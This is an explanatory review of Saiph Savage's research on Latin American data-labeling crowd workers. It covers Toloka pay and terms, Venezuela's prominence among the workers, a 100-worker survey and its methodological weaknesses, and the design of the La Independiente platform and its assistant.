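# Saiph Savage's research on data-labeling and crowd workers in Latin America

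## Data labeling in Latin America and how Savage studies it

Saiph Savage is a computer scientist at Northeastern University and the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México (UNAM). She studies data labelers, who mark images, text or sound by hand so an AI system can learn from them. Companies buy much of this labor as crowd work, in which an online platform offers small paid tasks to many people at once. Savage's projects with crowd workers in Latin America include a survey of 100 workers in 16 countries, a platform called La Independiente that her group designed with Latin American women, and a field experiment with a browser tool, CultureFit. Most of this is joint work, and its lead authors include Gianna Williams, Maya De Los Santos, José Emilio García and Carlos Toxtli.

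According to MIT Sloan, Savage says that AI has created millions of jobs, including data labeling, but that the people who use the finished product rarely see the workers, who often earn less than the minimum wage and have little chance of building a career. Will Heaven interviewed Savage on the subject for MIT Technology Review in 2020. *Why AI Needs To Address Its Invisible Human Worker Secret* (Low, 2020) reposts the article, which opens with the thousands of low-paid gig workers who help train many of the most successful models.

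### One task, from requester to payment

Suppose a carmaker needs street photographs in which every pixel has a label, such as road, pedestrian or tree. The carmaker is the requester, the company or person who posts tasks on a platform and pays for them. Workers choose tasks from a list, do them and submit the results.

Requesters have more control on some platforms than on others. Schmidt's *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (2019) reports that on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the oldest platform, the requester picks the workers, writes the instructions, checks the results and pays. Newer platforms such as Spare5 and Hive Work grew in response to the car industry's demand for accuracy. On these, the platform company does all of this, and workers and requesters have no contact. In mid-2018 one such company, Scale AI, charged requesters $6.40 for a fully labeled image, which can take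 a person up to two hours to label without software help. Schmidt concluded that no platform could make a profit at such prices while paying a Western minimum wage, and estimated that experienced workers earned one to two dollars an hour.

Savage's group recruited most of its workers on a different platform, Toloka. Under Toloka's terms of use (Toloka, 2026), each task has a fixed payment. Workers can decline a task, but when they register they agree that whatever a task pays is "adequate and sufficient". Toloka or the requester may reject work that doesn't meet the specification and that they cannot use. The worker then gets nothing, or a partial payment if some of the work is usable, and may get a chance to redo the task for no extra money. Workers have seven days to object to a rejection, and Toloka and the requester decide the outcome. Toloka aims to review work within seven days and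 pays within 30 days of accepting it, so payment can take 37 days even when the review is on time.

Workers are also not paid for the time they spend waiting between tasks. Toloka guarantees no minimum number of tasks or minimum income, and it does not normally pay for the tests that determine which tasks a worker may do. Savage calls this kind of time unpaid labor, and CultureFit is one of her attempts to measure and reduce it. Requesters' demand fluctuates, and Schmidt describes surplus workers as a buffer that lets a platform deliver quickly when demand peaks, at no cost the rest of the time because the platform pays only for work done.

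MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) follows Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia who labels data on a platform called Appen. Each task shows a price per unit, usually in cents. One task showed a satellite image of forest with no instructions beyond the labels "tree" and "not trees", and the system rejected every answer she tried. She cannot withdraw money until her balance reaches $10, and in some weeks she earns only $6 to $8. A task may also appear that brings in $300 in a few hours, but she has only seconds to claim it. AFP later found her working for five platforms at once, earning 5 to 25 US cents a task.

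### Toloka in 2023 and in 2026

Toloka began in 2014 inside Yandex, the Russian search company. Yandex's former parent, a Dutch company now called Nebius, sold its Russian holdings in 2024 but kept Toloka (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In May 2025, Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Bezos Expeditions, led a new investment round in Toloka. Nebius still holds most of the economic stake but gave up its majority of the votes.

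When Savage's group did its fieldwork in 2023, Toloka was best known for simple tasks such as identifying objects in images and sorting search queries. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) found that Toloka workers also labeled data for two Russian facial-recognition firms, NTechLab and Tevian, and often submitted photographs of their own faces. PayPal was no longer an option for withdrawing earnings, but a payout page that Toloka published around mid-2023 offered the payment service Payoneer almost everywhere, with a 2 percent fee and a $20 minimum. Toloka warned on the page that Payoneer would charge another dollar per payment from July 15, which would bring the total fee on a $20 withdrawal to $1.40, or 7 percent.

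Toloka's founder, Megorskaya, now describes the company differently. In *Toloka fuels next stage of growth with investment led by Bezos Expeditions*, she speaks of "PhD-level domain expertise" for language models and of virtual environments in which experts test AI agents. She says the company has more than 200,000 experts and annotators in over 100 countries. In Chowdhry's interview *Toloka*, she says language models turned simple labeling into a commodity and pushed the company toward expert work, though robotics has revived demand for a large general crowd. These are a chief executive's descriptions, and they include no figures for how much simple work remains or who gets it. Pay and task supply measured on Toloka in 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to the platform today.

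Venezuelans can apparently still join Toloka. Venezuela is on neither list of excluded places in the company's *Eligibility and Geographic Restrictions* (2026), last updated in May. Toloka applies extra checks to some countries it does not name, and may limit or refuse accounts as a result.

### Why so many of the workers are Venezuelan

The evidence on Venezuela's crisis and platform work comes mostly from other researchers and from journalists, not from Savage's group.

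Unstable oil prices, political turmoil and sanctions brought down Venezuela's oil-dependent economy from the mid-2010s. According to Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, by 2022, after some recovery, annual inflation was still 305.7 percent, the poverty rate was 81.5 percent, and the average monthly wage of $138 did not cover a household's basic food. Wages in bolívares lost value so quickly that even tiny payments in dollars became attractive. The country also had an educated middle class with internet connections, and many people owned laptops that the government had given to schoolchildren. Carmakers' demand for labeled images took off in 2017, just as hyperinflation set in, which Schmidt described to MIT Technology Review as "a freak coincidence".

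Schmidt interviewed five Spare5 workers in 2018, three of them Venezuelan. The Venezuelans earned $20 to $50 a week, enough for their neighbors to consider them well off. All three were training friends and relatives to do the same work, knowing that this would probably push pay down. Pay did seem to be falling. The other two workers, women in Brazil and Italy, said that some tasks had dropped from 5 cents to 2 after Venezuelans joined the platform, and one saw her weekly earnings halve from $100 to $50. Spare5 had recommended most of the five as especially successful, so an ordinary worker probably earned less.

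Two often-repeated figures from this period are that 200,000 Venezuelans were registered on labeling platforms and that Venezuelans made up 75 percent of the workforce. Both come from Schmidt and describe Spare5 and Hive Work (also known as Hive Micro) in 2018. Schmidt had no registration records and took the country shares from Alexa, Amazon's tool for analyzing web traffic. In Alexa's data, Venezuela's share was around 75 percent for Spare5 throughout 2018 and rose from 55 to 75 percent for Hive Work over the year. Hive's chief executive also said that the platform's crowd had grown from 100,000 to 300,000 in six months. From this and similar growth at Spare5, Schmidt inferred that at least 200,000 Venezuelans must have been looking for work on the two platforms.

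MIT Technology Review wrote that these people "had registered" by mid-2018. Botero Castro, López Molina and Sanabria Restrepo (2023), in *Latin America*, repeated the number for platforms "like" those two. The original inference is looser than either version suggests. Web traffic measures visits, and someone who labels images all day probably loads many more pages than a hobbyist, so 75 percent of the traffic could come from a smaller share of the people. Workers also went back and forth between the two sites. The figures are decent evidence of a sudden surge in 2018, but they can't be used to estimate Toloka's workforce, or any platform's in 2026.

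The same traffic data led Julián Posada, now an assistant professor at Yale, to a dissertation topic and eventually a book, *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026. Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that Schmidt had shown the Venezuelan numbers at a conference but could not explain them. Posada planned fieldwork in the region but, because of the pandemic, collected all of the data online in 2020 and 2021.

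Posada argues in the book that the platforms supplying AI training data profit from economic crisis and precarious labor. This is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's view that the crisis was a coincidence for the industry, and with Schmidt's observation that platforms hardly needed to recruit because workers found them by word of mouth. The crisis may have been a coincidence, but at least one company, Scale AI, then built a recruitment strategy on it, which supports Posada's argument at least for the years after 2018. According to MIT Technology Review, Scale entered Venezuela in 2019 with referral codes and a social media campaign for its worker platform, Remotasks. In 2020 it launched a program there that promised minimum hourly wages and bonuses. It later stopped paying for hours beyond 60 a week, cut the bonuses and closed the program in April 2021. Many workers say they never received their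 last payment, while Scale says its records show nothing outstanding.

### Venezuela beside other countries

Tubaro and colleagues' comparison of Venezuela with Argentina and Brazil gives an idea of how extreme the Venezuelan case is. They gave workers in all three countries the same questionnaire of more than 100 questions, as a paid task on the platform Microworkers and, for part of the Spanish-language sample, on Clickworker. They also interviewed workers in each country.

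| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Years of data collection | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2021–22 |
| Average monthly platform pay | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Platform pay is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Pay goes mainly to necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |

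Venezuelans did the most tasks and earned the least, partly because they accepted work that others refused. In Argentina, labeling was mostly a sideline for young men who wanted to save in dollars while inflation eroded their wages. In Brazil, the workers were mostly women, often with children and no adequate job, who did tasks in short gaps during the day. Tools and training for Latin American crowd workers therefore have to serve people with very different reasons for doing the work.

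The $70 average is about half the average Venezuelan wage cited in the same paper, so high total earnings cannot explain why people join. But the $70 average includes the 36 percent who did fewer than ten tasks a month, and workers receive it in a currency that keeps its value. Tubaro and colleagues say that representativeness hardly applies, since nobody knows the full population of platform workers. Their respondents were active on two particular platforms, neither of them Toloka, and chose to answer a long questionnaire for money.

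In a companion study, *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) examine the supply chain across continents. They collected 908 questionnaires from France, 294 from Madagascar and 2,428 from Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America. They also interviewed 92 people in France, 58 Spanish-speaking workers, 215 people in Madagascar (180 of them workers) and managers of three companies in Egypt. The samples differ too much for strict comparison, and the researchers treat them as linked case studies.

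Venezuelans were at the bottom of the market. They solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. They sold sets of selfies for face recognition at $3 to $5 and worried about where the pictures would go. To cash out, they had to go through several layers of online payment companies, individual brokers and black-market dealers, each with its own fees and risks. Fuentes described the same problem from her time in Venezuela, where few places accepted electronic wallets and the dealers who exchanged the money charged high commissions or were frauds.

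One platform had also imposed a quota limiting Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in international projects. The stated reasons were diversity among the workers and complaints about quality. Interviewees instead cited power cuts, slow connections and old computers. While the quota lasted, the permitted tasks ran out before slower workers could finish, and some other workers wrote scripts to get around the quota. Many believed that Colombians were paid more for the same task, but the study did not test this.

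Malagasy workers, by contrast, often had employment contracts with local firms and steadier pay, but the contracts were short and wages lagged behind inflation. Tubaro and colleagues conclude that workers do badly fundamentally because AI companies outsource this labor, which keeps workers away from the money and bargaining power, and not because they lack employment contracts. In their view, legal reclassification alone would not change this.

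### Savage's approach

Savage studies these conditions as a software designer. In early 2021, she was a visiting professor at Carnegie Mellon, directed a human-computer interaction lab at West Virginia University and co-directed UNAM's Civic Innovation Lab, according to The TWIML AI Podcast's *A Future of Work for the Invisible Workers in A.I* (2021). Her group asks workers what they need, builds a tool and tests it with them. For La Independiente, it used co-design, in which the people who will use a tool help design it.

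The group also builds tools that run alongside a platform without needing its consent, which matters when the company benefits from a surplus of waiting workers. A worker installs the software in her browser, and it helps her find tasks or track her pay. Such a tool can save her time or steer her toward better tasks, but it doesn't change how much each task pays or who can reject her work. She also remains subject to the platform's rules. Toloka can suspend accounts for using bots or scripts to perform tasks, unless the task terms allow them, and for trying to get around its eligibility filters. A tool that only displays information seems safe under those rules, but she might lose her account if the tool acts for her.

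## The survey of 100 crowd workers in 16 countries

Research on how crowd workers see their own work has dealt mostly with the United States and India. For *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), Williams, De Los Santos, Alexandra To and Savage surveyed 100 Toloka workers in 16 countries of the region. The manuscript was received on July 15, 2023, so the answers date from when Toloka was still best known for simple tasks.

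The team also presented the survey at a conference as *Mapping the Crowdsourcing Workforce in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025). De Los Santos lists the paper on a *Publications* page under the 2024 Mexican International Conference on Human-Computer Interaction. The paper's abstract includes the finding that crowd work is a step toward independence and mentions tensions over "data extraction", but leaves out isolation and gender, which take up much of the longer paper.

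### The questionnaire and the sample

The questionnaire had 73 questions, some open-ended and others asking workers to rate a statement from 1 to 5. To judge social class, the team borrowed from Latin American censuses and asked workers whether they owned or rented their homes, and about the number of rooms, the building materials, water and electricity, cars and appliances, and the size of the household.

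Williams and colleagues used Toloka's filters to sample each country in proportion. They don't say what workforce figures they used, so it is unclear whether the sample mirrors Toloka's workforce in the region. Venezuelans made up 36 percent and Brazilians 24 percent. The other countries, including Mexico, appear on a map, but the text gives no percentages for them. Half of the respondents were women, 59 percent were single, and 40 percent were between 25 and 35. A bachelor's degree was held by 31 percent, and 25 percent had vocational training. Data labeling was the most common work at 35 percent, followed by software testing and surveys at 25 percent each and translation at 13 percent.

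All the workers surveyed lived in their home country, so the survey leaves out Venezuelans who emigrated and label data abroad, as Oskarina Fuentes Anaya does in Colombia. The ILO, the United Nations' labor agency, later surveyed more than a thousand online platform workers in the region. Eight percent were migrants, and nearly half of those were Venezuelan.

A larger problem is that the questionnaire had no Portuguese version, although Brazil supplied the second-largest group. The team wrote it in Spanish and English, with the English version meant for the Caribbean and other English-speaking places. Brazilians who read neither language well could not take part, and those who took part had to describe their families and feelings in a foreign language.

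This also affects the paper's conclusions about class. It describes most respondents as middle class, partly because all of them knew English. But among Brazilians, the questionnaire itself favored people who knew foreign languages. English is also much rarer in the ILO's survey data. *Mujeres en la economía de plataformas* (2026), by the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB) and the ILO, reports that 22 percent of the men and 13.2 percent of the women spoke English fluently, though fluency is a higher bar than knowing the language.

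The other signs of middle-class status are computers and concrete-brick houses. In Venezuela, though, many laptops came from the government, and a solid house may date from before the economy collapsed, so neither is good evidence of what a family can afford now. In its discussion section, the paper switches to calling the workers "middle and lower-class".

The paper also describes the answer scale in two incompatible ways. In the survey design, 1 means "completely disagree" and 5 means "completely agree". In the analysis, 1 means "agree", 2 "completely agree", 4 "disagree" and 5 "completely disagree", which would reverse the findings. The results for one question show that a high number almost certainly means agreement. The paper reports that 73 percent agreed or completely agreed that crowd work had helped them become financially independent, and that the mean was 4.06. If agreement had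 counted as 1 or 2, the mean could not have been higher than 2.81, even if everyone else had chosen 5. The table therefore treats high numbers as agreement, which also fits the workers' comments.

| Subject of the statement | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd work leaves time for self-care | 4.52 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Crowd work brings financial independence | 4.06 | 4 | 1.06 |
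| Family and friends respect the work | 3.95 | 4 | 1.23 |
| Connections with other workers are needed | 3.58 | 4 | 1.22 |
| I feel close to my coworkers on Toloka | 2.71 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Gender affects the results of crowd work | 2.10 | 2 | 1.20 |

A translator hired through the freelance platform Upwork translated the Spanish answers to the open-ended questions into English, and the Spanish-speaking authors checked the translations. The team then grouped the answers into ten categories drawn from the answers themselves, and then into six broad themes. The paper illustrates these themes with quotations but rarely reports how many workers expressed each view.

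Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their 100 respondents do not represent Latin American crowd workers and say they were not aiming for statistical significance. They warn against treating the region as uniform, note that workers in some countries may use platforms other than Toloka, and recommend interviews and closer study of Venezuela, Brazil and Colombia. They wrongly call their survey the first study of crowd workers in the region, as Schmidt and Posada had both studied them earlier.

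### Money and respect at home

The workers' comments give some idea of what they meant by financial independence. One wrote that "for the first time I can buy myself things without having to ask anyone". Others paid for food, electricity or their studies, and most contributed to household expenses. A housewife whose only income came from Toloka expected it to help her "become independent one day".

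Average pay was under $10 a day. Ninety percent of the respondents worked on Toloka once or twice a week, for most of the day. If the average refers to days worked, a typical worker earned less than $20 a week from Toloka. Assuming an eight-hour day, that is less than $1.25 an hour, near the bottom of the one to two dollars that Schmidt had estimated for experienced labelers. SEGIB and OIT report a similar weekly figure, a median of $20, for women who work only on small-task platforms. For most people, "financial independence" probably meant having some money of their own, but not enough to live on. That can still matter a great deal to someone who once had to ask relatives for money. Many Venezuelans depend on platform pay for necessities and may have understood the question differently from a Brazilian with another job, but the paper does not break the answers down by country.

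Most respondents also agreed that their family and friends respected the work. "My family likes seeing me work on crowdsourcing platforms", one wrote. Another said relatives excused her from family events so she could work. The respect often depended on the pay. One worker's family didn't fully understand the job but took it more seriously once it paid about as much as the worker's main job. The authors also write that workers were proud of their work, but they give no rating for pride, and most of the comments they quote are about other people's respect.

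Williams and colleagues contrast this with India, citing *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues, 2022), a qualitative study of low-income women on a crowd work platform. Those women had to seek their families' permission, got little encouragement and often had to hide that they were working, but they gained confidence and autonomy. Williams and colleagues add that Indian women often work under their husbands' supervision and hand over their earnings, whereas most of their own respondents worked unsupervised.

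They attribute the difference to region and culture, but the two groups differ in other ways. Half of the Latin American respondents were men, most were single, and the authors consider most of them middle class. Varanasi and colleagues studied only low-income women. A fair comparison would need low-income married women in Latin America, or single middle-class workers of both sexes in India.

The contrast with the United States is even weaker. According to Williams and colleagues, Americans often associate gig work with shame and precarious conditions. They base this on earlier literature, including a general research agenda on the gig economy, and did not question any American workers themselves. Their own respondents also worked in precarious conditions if they earned less than $10 for most of a day's work. Workers may differ in what they compare the job with, since a few dollars a day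 can earn someone respect where local wages have collapsed.

The survey also reached only people still working on Toloka, so it missed anyone who had quit because of rejected tasks or low pay. And since Toloka lets requesters reject work, some respondents may have hesitated to criticize crowd work in answers they submitted through the platform. Both effects would make the results look more favorable. The highest rating in the survey was for having time for self-care. One worker praised crowd work because it involved no commute, so one could work 12 hours a day and still have time to sleep, but a 12-hour day is not good evidence of decent conditions.

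### Contact with other workers

Respondents wanted contact with other workers because peers could explain unclear instructions, help with unfamiliar situations and perhaps solve problems faster than Toloka's technical support. One worker had sent suggestions to requesters through the contact panel and never got an answer.

Williams and colleagues report that 64 percent of the workers wanted contact with other workers, including 66 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men. These figures don't fit a sample that is half women, which would give an overall share of 58 percent. For the share to be 64 percent, seven-eighths of the people who answered would have to be women. Perhaps many men skipped the question, or one of the numbers is wrong. Williams and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. More than half of the sample probably wanted contact, but the size of the gap between women and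 men is uncertain.

Only 22 percent of respondents had used technology to contact other workers. Women had tried a wider range of tools, while men mostly used WhatsApp. This comparison covers only about 22 people, so it is weak evidence for designing different tools for men and women, and the authors say that doing so would need another study first.

Workers who did seek contact with other workers were not always pleased with it. One belonged to several Facebook groups for Toloka workers and found that members mostly bragged about good tasks and earnings. Another said that other workers came from different countries and that "most of them only care about trying to make a quick buck". Some had no interest in contact, and one thought that collaboration had nothing to do with the job. The paper refers only to "some" participants and gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether distrust was common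 or limited to a handful of people. The worker who made the "quick buck" remark also made the paper's most strongly worded comment on gender.

The evidence that workers felt isolated is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports the answers about feeling close to coworkers as "disagree". The mean of 2.71 is slightly below neutral, but the median is neutral, so at least half of the respondents were neutral or felt close to their coworkers. In the ILO survey, according to SEGIB and OIT, 19.8 percent of women named isolation as a risk of platform work, while 46.9 percent named economic insecurity, such as too few tasks or unstable income. People can want more contact without considering isolation one of their main problems. A tool that connects workers might therefore appeal to them most if it also helps them find tasks and get paid.

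### Whether gender matters

The researchers had expected women to have a harder time on Toloka than men, and were surprised that most respondents, women as well as men, disagreed that gender affects the results of crowd work. "The same job can be performed by a man or a woman", one wrote. Another called the supposed role of gender "an ideological creation". The finding is awkward for the researchers, who had already surveyed women on Toloka and designed La Independiente for them.

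Williams and colleagues respond that workers cannot see how an algorithm treats them. They cite research in which women on digital labor platforms got fewer tasks or lower pay, and conclude that Toloka's algorithm is "not necessarily neutral" even if it looks fair. They recommend auditing platforms and suggest teaching workers about possible disadvantages. But some of the research they cite is about TaskRabbit and Fiverr, where customers choose a person from a profile. On Toloka, workers pick tasks from a list, so bias would have to come from something else, such as the rules for which tasks a worker can see.

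The survey contains no evidence about this. Williams and colleagues had no records of which tasks Toloka showed to whom. They asked about pay, and half of their sample were women, but they don't report earnings by gender. They do report that women agreed more strongly with statements about connection and financial independence, and give a mean of 4.16 without making clear which question it belongs to. If it belongs to the one on financial independence, the men's mean would be about 3.96, and a difference that small could easily be chance in two groups of 50.

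The ILO survey suggests how the workers and the researchers could both be partly right. Median pay was $2.20 an hour for women and $2.90 for men. SEGIB and OIT found a relatively larger gap on platforms for small tasks than on freelance platforms, even though profiles on small-task platforms usually don't show workers' gender. Results can therefore be unequal even if no requester or algorithm treats women differently. Women in the survey were less likely to speak fluent English, the language of most tasks, and more likely to say they weren't qualified for the available work. They also worked a median of 16 hours a week, against 25 for men, which widened the gap in weekly earnings to $35.20 against $58.30.

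Williams and colleagues also note that women may have less time for crowd work because of other responsibilities. Gender could therefore affect what people earn even if workers are right that nobody on the platform discriminates. SEGIB and OIT caution that their figures do not adjust for education or type of work and that their survey is best read as a case study. They do not name Toloka among the platforms, and only 2.4 percent of their respondents lived in Venezuela, so the pay gap on Toloka remains unknown.

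### From isolation to digital colonialism

Digital colonialism is the claim that firms in rich countries profit from the data and labor of poorer countries in a way that continues colonial relations. MIT Technology Review's article about Fuentes was part of a 2022 series on "AI colonialism". *The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America* (Posada, 2021) makes a similar argument about data labeling. Posada found that a centuries-old division of labor persists, with requesters in advanced economies and workers in the Global South. Platforms restrict what workers can decide for themselves, and ideologies from the Global North make the arrangement seem legitimate.

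Williams and colleagues draw on Posada and add an argument about workers' isolation. They contend that platforms such as Toloka reward efficiency and individual achievement, and benefit when workers are online but cut off from one another, because isolated workers are less likely to organize. Workers then start to treat each other as competitors. Some avoid contact in the hope of earning more, which Williams and colleagues take as a sign that they have adopted the platform's colonial values. They quote Frantz Fanon, a theorist of decolonization, who wrote that colonizers had taught native intellectuals to see society as a collection of separate individuals. They compare crowd workers to the colonized and platforms to the colonial bourgeoisie. Workers supply labels, translations and information about their own cultures for less than $10 a day, while companies in the Global North profit.

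Data from outside the survey give some support to the economic part of this argument. In the ILO's data, 53 percent of workers had clients in another country, and about 90 percent of those clients were outside Latin America, mainly in the United States and Canada. However, about a third of workers had clients in their own country. Toloka is also an unusual example, because the paper defines digital colonialism as exploitation by the West, with American technology companies as the main case, while Toloka is Russian in origin and had Russian customers. Low pay for work that benefits firms abroad can be unfair whichever country the firms are in. Whether "colonialism" is the right word also depends on factors such as who sets the rules and whether workers have any realistic alternative, and the survey provides little evidence on either.

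The claim that platform design causes the isolation is harder to support. The survey recorded workers' perceptions, and some of their complaints concern design. They could find no clear way to collaborate, and some said that Toloka advertised a supportive space when they joined and later abandoned it. But people who do short tasks alone at home, for changing requesters and alongside strangers in other countries, might feel distant from one another on almost any platform. Competition for scarce tasks could also produce distrust, even if Toloka didn't intend it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare platforms with different designs or study what happens when a platform adds a way for workers to talk.

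Evidence from inside the companies would also help. For the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, researchers studying Venezuelan and Argentine data workers also interviewed managers and machine-learning practitioners, and examined the instructions that companies gave the workers. Such material can show what a company asked for and why. Williams and colleagues base their claim about motives partly on earlier research into how Uber and Lyft advertised to drivers, which is little evidence about Toloka.

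Their use of Fanon also means that no answer to the survey could count against their theory. The authors treat workers' desire for contact as evidence that the platform isolates them, but they treat a lack of desire for contact as evidence too, because the platform has supposedly taught workers to think this way. A simpler explanation for some of the reluctance is that workers had tried the Facebook groups and found them useless. Grohmann, in *Labor-atories of Digital Economies*, also sees Latin America as a place where capital tries out new forms of control, but gives equal weight to workers' struggles against that control, an approach that more readily allows that workers know what they are doing.

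The authors also trust the workers selectively. They accept what workers say about independence and family respect, but treat their view of gender as an illusion and their reluctance to collaborate as a colonial habit. They have some justification on gender, because a worker knows whether her family respects her job and whether she can now buy things for herself, but she cannot know how Toloka distributes tasks or what the men earn. But she knows better than anyone whether she wants to talk to other workers.

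Workers can be proud of their work and still be exploited. A Venezuelan can be proud to pay the electricity bill with money from Toloka, and the task can pay little precisely because so few other jobs would cover that bill. The survey supports the claim about pride for some workers. The claim about why pay is low rests on evidence about Venezuela's economy and what companies pay for labels, which doesn't depend on how workers feel about one another.

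## La Independiente, a platform designed with Latin American women, and later training

La Independiente began as a policy project about women in crowd work. In 2022, PIT Policy Lab, a Mexican organization that promotes technology in the public interest, was studying the subject with Savage's labs at UNAM and Northeastern. The main paper on the platform, De Los Santos, García and colleagues' *La Independiente* (2023), also has a co-author from the Tecnológico de Monterrey, Paola Ricaurte.

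The project's funders included the US National Science Foundation and the Feminist AI Research Network. The A+ Alliance, a coalition of technologists, activists and academics, runs the network with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre. Ricaurte, a member of the research team, also led the network's Latin American hub. The network takes projects from a paper to a prototype and, if they do well, to a pilot. PIT Policy Lab's *Incorporación de la perspectiva de género en el trabajo colectivo de IA* describes a plan to review policy, then build a tool to help women crowd workers communicate and advance professionally, and test it in a proof of concept.

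### The first survey

The team started with a 60-question survey in Spanish on Toloka, answered by 60 people in 12 countries. Respondents valued working from home on a flexible schedule. Most wanted a tool to help with their tasks. Sixty-three percent relied on translation apps, so the team identified language as a major obstacle.

A companion paper, De Los Santos, Chávez and colleagues' *Designing Ubiquitous Systems for Latin American and Caribbean Women Crowdworkers* (2023), adds that 75 percent of the women did crowd work as well as caring for their families. More than half had to negotiate their family responsibilities before they could do this work. Most wanted to hear from other women about handling tasks, learning skills and managing money.

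The accounts differ on who answered the survey. The companion paper counts 55 women. PIT Policy Lab counts 60 people, all women, and its founder, Martínez Pinto, writes of "more than 60 women" in *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Practice*. De Los Santos, García and colleagues cite the companion paper for their survey, so these are almost certainly the same people. Perhaps only 55 of the 60 were women, or the team dropped five incomplete answers. The 63 percent figure probably comes from the larger group, because it fits 38 people out of 60 but no whole number out of 55.

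A difference of five people hardly changes the percentages. It matters more whether men could take part. De Los Santos and colleagues write that the survey showed most Latin American crowd workers to be women with family responsibilities, but it could not have shown this if it recruited only women.

PIT Policy Lab, meanwhile, says that one in five of the region's crowd workers are women, and A+ Alliance's *Prototype* repeats the figure for crowd workers in general. PIT Policy Lab cites two studies for it, but one of them, by Varanasi and colleagues, is about India. Neither claim holds for Latin America as a whole, since women were a majority in Tubaro and colleagues' Brazilian sample but only about a third in the other two.

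### Design sessions with freelancers

For the co-design, the team recruited workers on Upwork, where freelancers compete for clients' projects. They chose people whose jobs generative AI might take over, such as content writers, translators and data-entry workers. The researchers asked the workers about their experience with gig work and AI, and explained what the technology could do, using ChatGPT as an example. In the sessions, they offered a series of prompts, encouraged everyone to contribute at least one idea and otherwise intervened little.

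De Los Santos and colleagues don't report how many people took part, where they lived or what each of them proposed. It is therefore impossible to tell which features came from the workers and which from the researchers. From the sessions and the survey together, the team drew three requirements:

- The platform should work in Spanish and English, because workers spent a lot of time translating instructions.
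- It should help them write work profiles that show their skills and also fit their culture and personal history.
- It should give them a community in which to learn from others' experience, find support and build a professional network.

The language requirement has the clearest evidence, but like the survey, it leaves out Portuguese. The case for culturally resonant profiles is weaker. De Los Santos and colleagues argue that storytelling plays a major role in Latin America and cite the psychologist Jerome Bruner, but the idea they take from him, that people make sense of their lives by turning them into stories, applies everywhere.

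The two groups of workers also had different jobs. Upwork freelancers need an attractive profile and have to do well in interviews with clients, while data labelers on Toloka pick tasks from a list and rarely have a client to impress. Two of the three tools the team later built are for profiles and interviews, so they would mostly help freelancers.

### What the team built

The profile writer is a web plugin. A worker enters her strengths and experience in a form and chooses a tone, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, writes a biography that she can paste into her online profiles. The paper quotes part of the prompt, an instruction to write a biography of a crowd worker in the chosen tone. The quoted part doesn't mention culture, so any cultural content would have to come from the worker's answers or the rest of the prompt.

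The other plugin is a virtual coach for client interviews. It works in several languages and helps the worker write effective prompts for the AI, which is supposed to make interviews less stressful.

La Independiente stores what workers choose to share about their skills, the platforms that interest them and the tasks they have done. Users can comment on platforms and rate each other's comments. A conversational assistant searches all this information for advice or for people with particular skills. According to the A+ Alliance's project page, the assistant would also take on the personality of Latin American heroines and recommend other women with similar interests, expertise and experience.

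General chatbots can now write a biography or rehearse an interview in Spanish, so the two plugins would offer a worker much less today than in 2023. Chatbots are less likely to have recent information about requesters, such as which ones on Toloka rejected good work last week, so the platform would still offer something different if it could collect that information.

### How the assistant finds an answer

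The assistant first classifies a worker's question by topic: other users (such as who knows about translation and Excel), platforms and tasks, or anything else. To train the classifier, the team collected about 2,000 questions from Toloka users and labeled each with its class. The classifier is a support vector machine, which treats each question as a point in space and looks for the boundaries that separate the classes by the widest margin.

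For a question about people, the assistant searches the users' skills and shows the three closest matches. For a question about tasks, it searches the workers' comments. ChatGPT answers all other questions.

To find the closest matches, the software turns the question and each entry into a vector, or list of numbers, and measures the angle between them. In the simplest version, each position stands for one skill, with a 1 if the text mentions it and a 0 if it doesn't. If the positions stand for translation, Excel and design, the question becomes (1,1,0). The similarity score is the cosine of the angle. With ones and zeros, that is the number of skills the two vectors share divided by the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of its number of ones.

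| Worker's skills | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | (1,0,0) | 1 ÷ (√2 × √1) | 0.71 |
| Translation, Excel, design | (1,1,1) | 2 ÷ (√2 × √3) | 0.82 |

The assistant shows the worker with all three skills first, which is sensible because she has both of the skills in the question. But the score also penalizes long profiles. Someone who lists eight skills, including translation and Excel, scores only 0.5 and ranks behind the worker who knows translation alone. The workers who supplied the first data each gave three answers per topic, which limits the problem, but it could get worse once users can list as many skills as they like. De Los Santos and colleagues don't say how their software turns words into numbers, and a more refined method might reduce the effect.

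Comparing content in this way suits a new platform. The main alternative, collaborative filtering, typically recommends what similar users have liked, so it needs records from many users, and La Independiente had none. Around 100 Latin American Toloka users supplied information for the database. They listed three technical skills, three soft skills and three platforms of interest, and commented on their last four completed tasks. If all 100 did so, the assistant had about 400 comments to search, the vast majority about Toloka.

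A close match isn't necessarily good advice, though. The prototype didn't check what users wrote about themselves or moderate their posts, and the team left both for later. De Los Santos and colleagues also want the assistant to tell users when it has no answer. A classifier with three classes normally assigns every question to one of them, however poor the fit. The assistant would therefore need an extra rule, such as a minimum score, but the paper doesn't describe one.

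### The policy forum

On July 26 and 27, 2023, the team held an online forum on crowd work policy for decision makers and experts. Forty people attended on the first day and 26 on the second. The workshops and panels identified three problems: unequal pay, discrimination and harassment on platforms, and the small share of women in science and technology.

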